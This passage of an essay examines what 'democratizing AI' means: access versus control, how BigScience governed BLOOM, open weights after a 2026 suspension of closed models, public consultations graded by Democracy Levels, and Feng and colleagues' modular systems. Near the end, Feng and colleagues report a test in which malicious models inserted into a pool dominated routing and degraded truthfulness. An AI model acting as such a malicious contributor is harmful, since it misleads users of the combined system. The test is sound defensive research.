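Lin asks whether democratizing AI would reduce algorithmic injustice, meaning the way AI can deepen unjust differences in power between social groups. The answer depends on the kind of democratization. Wider use can help, as when Google's system for detecting a diabetic eye disease reaches parts of India with too few eye doctors. It can also spread harm, as when many American hospitals adopted an algorithm that gave Black patients less support. Letting more people develop AI may change little if they all build on the same few pretrained models, because the same groups could then be rejected by one system after another. Public governance can also fail, because industry can capture regulators and majorities can outvote minorities. Lin's argument therefore doesn't support treating public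 control as a cure. But the examples of harmful access do support the central distinction, since they show that wider use can leave a group with less power.

### When experts or competition might do instead

Steingrüber and Baum (2025) take the doubt further in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*. They ask why the people affected by an AI system, rather than ethics experts, should decide what it may do.

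One answer is that large groups decide well. Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a vote between two options, one of them correct. If voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. Steingrüber and Baum note that real voters seldom meet the conditions, and that a panel of experts could use the theorem too. The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists, whereas much of the case for democracy here starts from doubt about whether moral questions have one.

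A second answer, to which they give most of their attention, is that imposing contested values through AI can amount to illegitimate coercion. To make this work, a defender of democracy has to show four things:

- An AI system's rules can coerce its users.
- Such coercion would be unjustified.
- A democratic procedure would justify it.
- Rule by experts could not prevent or justify it.

Their example is an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. This may be coercive if everyone has to shop through that one assistant, but not if its owner can easily use another or walk to the shop. A market with many differently designed assistants would therefore protect users from coercion without anybody voting.

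This is a problem for the contrast between access and control, because access to alternatives can partly substitute for control. Bus passengers who can switch to a rival line have less need for a vote on the timetable than passengers who cannot. But alternatives only protect people who choose which system to use. A patient whom a hospital's software ranks low, or a job applicant whom an employer's software rejects, cannot pick a different program. Steingrüber and Baum themselves ultimately favour combining expert judgement with public input, with safeguards against monopoly.

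### Zimmermann's defence of democratic control

In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (2025), the philosopher Annette Zimmermann, with Zeppa and other colleagues, describes eight "traps", arguments against democratizing AI that seem plausible but that they consider misconceptions. They accept that democratization may have real drawbacks, but they think people dismiss it too early.

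In her essay *How to really democratize AI*, Zimmermann answers two common objections. The first is that democracies decide badly. She replies that control by corporate boards and technology elites is worse, and that the faults of democratic institutions are a reason to repair them. The second is that control is impossible because a few firms already dominate AI. She replies that such fatalism is self-fulfilling. Her second reply is better, since in the first she mostly asserts that corporate and elite control is worse. She also identifies government purchasing as a practical place to start. Several German states use police software from the American company Palantir under names such as HessenData. She wants public input before officials sign such contracts, and citizens can give it without understanding how the software works.

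Zimmermann's book *Democratizing AI* (2026) extends the argument. According to the publisher's description, she holds that deploying AI is a political act, and that there is a "democratic legitimacy deficit" because a small elite makes the decisions while the risks fall on everyone. Her remedies combine regulation from above with civic participation, stronger unions for technology workers, and publicly owned open-source AI. The book also includes responses by seven critics and her reply. Her programme is broader than the mass participation that Himmelreich attacks, and he could support regulation. She agrees with Subramonian and colleagues about access. According to the announcement of her May 2026 talk, *How to Fight the Broligarchy by Democratizing AI*, widespread access to generative AI doesn't automatically give ordinary people control over how companies build and use it.

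### Citing theory without sharing power

If reviewers began to expect political theory, authors could add a paragraph on Habermas and change nothing else. Subramonian and colleagues partly concede this when they warn against "hit and run" citations and say that researchers must also address their field's dominant practices. They still call engagement with democratic theory a "necessary precondition" for democratizing these technologies. That goes too far, because a team could give speakers of a language a binding veto over their recordings without having read Fraser.

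Commercial AI laboratories have similarly adopted the language of "participation" without the practice. Lin cites a survey which found that their approach to public involvement was piecemeal and gave participants no decision-making power.

The best defence of the recommendation is that theory makes a claim easier to check. If the translation team calls its project deliberative, a reader can ask who debated, what they decided and whether the team followed the decision, whereas "We democratize translation" gives the reader nothing specific to check. A plain statement of who can overrule the researchers would help the reader as much as a citation, and would be harder to fake.

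## What open models and public consultations change about control

Subramonian and colleagues did not study how companies release models, so applying their argument to open models means extending it. But they hold that the interests of private companies determine how language technology and machine learning develop. To support this claim, they cite OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of their own consultations, a 2022 paper on measuring bias that Talat led and Subramonian co-wrote, and *Open (For Business)* (2023) by David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker, on concentrated power and "open" AI. They offer no data of their own on the claim, so it is a premise of their argument rather than a finding.

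An open-weight model is a model that anyone can download and run because its developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training. Publishing weights widens access, but people disagree about whether it also gives anyone outside the developer more control.

### Who made the decisions about BLOOM

BLOOM, the multilingual model of 2022, is a good test because two of the later critics, Subramonian and Talat, helped to make it. In *BLOOM*, Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) present the model "as a step towards democratizing this powerful technology". Subramonian and Talat are both on the paper's very long list of co-authors, so they may not have chosen this wording themselves.

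When the 2024 study's three questions are applied to that sentence, the target is large language models and the cause is an open-access model that hundreds of researchers built together. The sentence gives no goal, so an annotator would have left that column blank, although the abstract later mentions making future research and applications easier, which is a goal of access. Learning about control requires a fourth question about who decided what.

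Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), in *BigScience*, describe how the project behind BLOOM worked.

| Decision | Who made it | How |
|---|---|---|
| To train a very large language model | One person each from Hugging Face and the two organizations that built and run Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer | Talks in late 2020 and early 2021 |
| Which topics to work on | Participants, in working groups that grew from 10 to 30 | Participants could start new groups as the need arose |
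| How to build the model and its data | The working groups and their chairs | Consensus, after dealing with the concerns of participants whom a decision affected or who had relevant expertise |
| Which values to adopt | Participants in general | Meetings and written comments on a draft charter, then a questionnaire on the final version |

The project gave people with no tie to Hugging Face far more than access, because they helped choose the languages, the data and the tests. The organizers also approached universities, national libraries and advocacy groups while the goals were still open. A French public grant paid for the computing, which gave an elected government at least a distant role.

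But only those who joined had a say. More than 1,200 people registered, and Akiki and colleagues could trace direct contributions to the released work from 365 of them, living in 38 countries. Only 24 answered a survey at the end, and most of those had a background in computer science. The project's founders had objected that the people whom language models might hurt most had no oversight of the models. BigScience brought in a wider range of researchers, but Akiki and colleagues describe no body that could represent the speakers of BLOOM's 46 languages or the people who would later be affected by the model.

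Hugging Face also kept more influence than the consensus rule suggests. The project had to fit the supercomputer's timetable, and when consensus was too slow for a deadline, the company often provided resources to solve the problem. Two of its employees managed the programme, and most discussion took place on its internal chat system. Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have achieved as much without this help, and some participants wanted more steering.

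"A step towards democratizing" is a fair description of how BigScience built BLOOM, as long as it is clear that the project shared power among researchers and not with the public. The phrase fits the release less well, because anyone who downloaded BLOOM could use it under a licence the project had written but could no longer affect what had gone into it.

When a company trains a model privately and then publishes the weights, outsiders can use the model but had no part in the decisions that shaped it, and they often cannot see what those decisions were. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Firefox maker Mozilla, examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. It also describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights,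 data and code. The Swiss model was presumably not among the 16, but it shows that fuller disclosure is possible.

### What a downloaded copy protects against

The best recent argument for open weights is the suspension of two closed models in June 2026. The US government told Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), Anthropic shut both models off for every customer to be sure of complying, and a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order. On 30 June, in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls and that access would begin to return the next day.

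For more than two weeks, customers everywhere were without a service they had lost with no say in the decision. Someone running an open-weight model on their own machine would have been unaffected. A government can punish people for using a model or stop them buying chips, but neither it nor the developer can switch off a copy on somebody else's computer. Releasing a model's weights therefore transfers real power to users, beyond giving them access.

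Owners of a copy can also examine and change it. An industry letter of July 2026, quoted by Willison, argued that open weights let a broad community of researchers find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. Franco Giandana Gigena (2026), in *Openness in AI development*, written for the digital rights group Access Now, similarly argues that openness can increase people's agency over AI. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, goes further, describing open weights as the one thing that lets activists fight authoritarianism. That is too strong, since activists fought it before such models existed, but dissidents have good reason not to depend on a service that a company can monitor or a state can close.

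Customers can credibly threaten to leave a supplier only if the alternative is good enough. On 1 September 2026, according to Mozilla, the four highest-scoring models on one widely used index were closed and the next four were open. The research group Epoch AI estimated that open models lag closed ones by about four months on average. A customer who switches gives up a few months of progress, which many would accept. As Steingrüber and Baum argued about AI assistants, people who can easily go elsewhere need a vote less.

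However, they gain control over their own copy, which is different from public control. In the World Economic Forum article *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan of the AI company Reflection reports that three providers account for about 88% of US businesses' use of AI models through online interfaces, and presents open weights as the way from renting to owning. The owner, though, is whoever runs the model. If a hospital replaces a rented model with a downloaded one, it no longer has to worry about its supplier, but the patients whom the software ranks have no more say than before.

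One of Mozilla's own examples suggests that communities sometimes gain control by limiting what they share. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence written to keep the recordings with the communities that gave them. Publishing everything for anyone to use would have widened access but left those communities with less control.

### What stays with the developers

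People who download a model can retrain it for their own purposes, but they start from somebody else's choices about data, languages and size. Few can afford to train one from scratch. BLOOM's makers needed a grant of computing time on a national supercomputer, and Le Scao and colleagues observed that only well-resourced organizations could pay for training at that scale.

The number of open models can hide this dependence. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, counted 2,969,238 open models on Hugging Face on 5 August 2026. When they collected 61 models from academic laboratories for an experiment, most descended from a few families of base models, the general-purpose models that others adapt. Their request form weakens this evidence, because it asked for adaptations of major open models such as Llama and Qwen. Feng and colleagues also attribute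 the pattern more generally to there being only a handful of high-quality open base models widely available.

A developer keeps some power even after publishing a model. It cannot recall that model, but it can decline to publish the next one, and the published copy will go out of date. Four months is a noticeable lag in this field, so users who depend on a company to keep publishing models are only somewhat more independent than its paying customers.

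Tim Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, complains more broadly that two seemingly contradictory letters from the AI industry point towards the same future. This fits the argument of Subramonian and colleagues well, because people can debate at length whether companies should publish their models or guard them without asking why the decision belongs to companies.

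### When a public might refuse

If the public could decide, it might choose to keep some models closed. Elizabeth Seger, who led the work on the four meanings of "democratization", examined the reasons later the same year with Dreksler and other colleagues in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They accept that open-sourcing has brought large net benefits for most software and AI so far, and they count decentralized control among its advantages. But they argue that for some highly capable models the risks may outweigh the benefits, for example if a model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure.

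Seger and colleagues' argument depends on a difference between models and ordinary software. Publishing a program's code usually helps defenders, who can find and fix flaws. With a powerful model, attackers can remove the safeguards and train in new dangerous abilities, while defenders face slow research and can't make everyone install a fix. Seger and colleagues recommend considering alternatives such as gradual release, special access for researchers and auditors, and democratic oversight of development decisions. They offer public control as a possible substitute for open release, which many supporters of open weights see as a way to get that control.

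They also stress that release is irreversible. This protected owners of open models in June 2026, because no company could withdraw their copies, but it also means that no parliament can withdraw them. If a public votes to keep a model closed, it can change its mind the next year, but if it votes to publish, later voters cannot undo the decision. This is a democratic reason for caution that doesn't depend on how dangerous the model is.

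Michael Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, considers the extreme case of artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people. He worries that whoever controls a superintelligence could end everyone else's liberties. By "democratizing" he means giving many people access. He distinguishes this from letting a majority decide what a single AI does, which he thinks could force everyone to live as the majority wants.

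Dickens sketches a plan in which everyone first receives an AI assistant of moderate ability. Developers then give everyone each new generation too, making it only slightly better than the last so that it could not defeat all the existing assistants combined. A developer who kept a new generation to itself would risk a conflict with the rest of the world that it could not win. Dickens would rather pause development. He gives the plan perhaps a 1–10% chance of preventing a developer from hoarding power, and doubts that it would help with his other worry, that bad actors could use their own superintelligence to do catastrophic damage if attack is easier than defence.

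The plan would spread power through access, but it still depends on governance. To keep each step small, countries would need a binding agreement, a way to monitor computer chips and a way to shut down any developer who cheated. Dickens rejects majority rule over what an AI does, but he wishes people could vote on whether companies may build unsafe superintelligence at all.

None of this shows that companies should control the models. Anthropic did not sign the July letter and published its own proposals. It supports open models where the risks are limited but wants mandatory safety testing for sufficiently powerful ones, tighter controls on chip exports and action against large-scale copying of models. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya found the company's cybersecurity concerns credible, but warned that restrictions may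 favour large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated actors from obtaining advanced capabilities. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants frontier models to stay with a few accountable labs, and judged his position coherent but also very convenient.

The word "accountable" is the weak point in that argument. Danger to the public is a good reason to restrict access, but it is at least as good a reason for restriction by a body the public can influence as for restriction by a seller. A government order is also not automatically an exercise of public control. The Commerce Department belongs to an elected government, but the order of June 2026 was aimed at foreign nationals, who have no vote in the United States.

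### How much companies let the public decide

Public consultations address who chooses a model's rules before people use it, a question that open weights leave unanswered. OpenAI funded experiments through "Democratic inputs to AI" but did not commit to following their results. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI (2023), a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for an AI system. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic removed duplicates, altered the principles slightly and used them to train a research model. Anthropic later used one clause in training a model that it deployed.

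Subramonian and colleagues grant that these projects seem to engage more deeply than most with what democratic AI would mean, but object that they "do not critically examine questions of power and control". They make this objection in one sentence and analyse neither project. One way to check it is the Democracy Levels framework from Ovadya and colleagues' *Democratic AI is Possible*, which grades how much of a decision an organization has handed over, using rules about persuasion by AI as its example.

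| Level | What the democratic process does | What happens to the rules on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company writes them |
| 1 | Informs the company | Participants make recommendations, which the company interprets |
| 2 | Produces a complete decision | The rules take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | Binds the company | The rules take effect without a veto, if they are feasible |
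| 4 | Starts automatically | A set event, such as a new deployment, triggers a binding process |
| 5 | Governs itself | Democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes take place |

Ovadya and colleagues say Collective Constitutional AI was arguably moving from level 0 to level 1. It would have reached level 2 if Anthropic had decided beforehand how it would edit the public's principles and on what grounds it could reject them, and level 3 if it had made a binding commitment to adopt them. They also put Meta's Community Forums at level 1, although two of them work at Meta. So the charge holds up in practice for these cases, because participants could influence the answer but the company chose the question and made the final decision.

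A high level is not enough either, because binding a company to a badly made decision could be worse than merely advising it. Meta's Oversight Board regularly makes binding decisions about individual posts, which puts it at level 4, but Meta did not design the board to represent its users, and the board's wider policy advice is only at level 1. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also assess whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the organization can legally bind itself, and whether the public trusts the process.

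The levels also apply to one area of decision at a time. A company could be at level 5 on how politely its chatbot declines a request and at level 0 on whether to train a more powerful one. Subramonian and colleagues found that the target in claims to "democratize AI" was too broad to mean much, and quoting a level without naming the decision has the same problem.

Ovadya and colleagues think individuals should ideally make most choices about their own use of AI. They see a stronger case for collective decisions where the effects fall on other people, where those people cannot easily opt out, and where the stakes justify the effort. This suggests that open weights and collective decisions meet different needs. A writer who dislikes a chatbot's manner can download a model and change it without affecting anyone else, but people exposed to a weapon that a model helped to design need a say in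 decisions that others make, which a downloadable model does not give them.

### Contributing a model without governing the system

Feng and colleagues tried a third approach, in which many people supply parts of one AI system. They wrote to 236 researchers, received the 61 models mentioned above, and used 14 existing methods to combine up to 32 of them. Some methods send each question to one suitable model, some have models revise one another's answers, and others merge the models' weights. The best combinations beat single large models by up to 15%, although those were mainly open models from around 2024.

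Feng and colleagues cite the 2024 paper once, as background for dividing the democratization of AI into governance, development, use and profits. The paper took that division from others, and Feng and colleagues do not cite its own findings. Judging by this citation, researchers use the paper as a reference on democratization, but it has not necessarily changed how they write about the topic.

In substance, though, Feng and colleagues do much of what the 2024 paper recommends. They specify that they are democratizing development, and say their work "does not implement collective governance" because they assembled and ran the systems themselves. They also admit that "participation" in their study meant agreeing to the inclusion of a model that its makers had already released.

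Because each contribution remains a separate model, its maker can refuse to join, set conditions or withdraw, and the organizers can rebuild the system without it. BLOOM's contributors could not keep this power, which is stronger when the contribution is hard to replace. But it gives contributors no vote on what the whole system is for, and it gives the system's eventual users no power.

Feng and colleagues' safety tests also show why somebody has to decide who may take part. When they put two malicious models into a pool of eight, the method that picks one model per question chose a malicious one 82–93% of the time, and its score on a test of truthfulness fell from 0.65 to 0.19. In another test, a single model's views could completely determine that method's answers. Methods that combined several models' answers were much less affected by the malicious models, so the choice of algorithm,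 which the researchers made in this experiment, partly sets how much power each contributor has.
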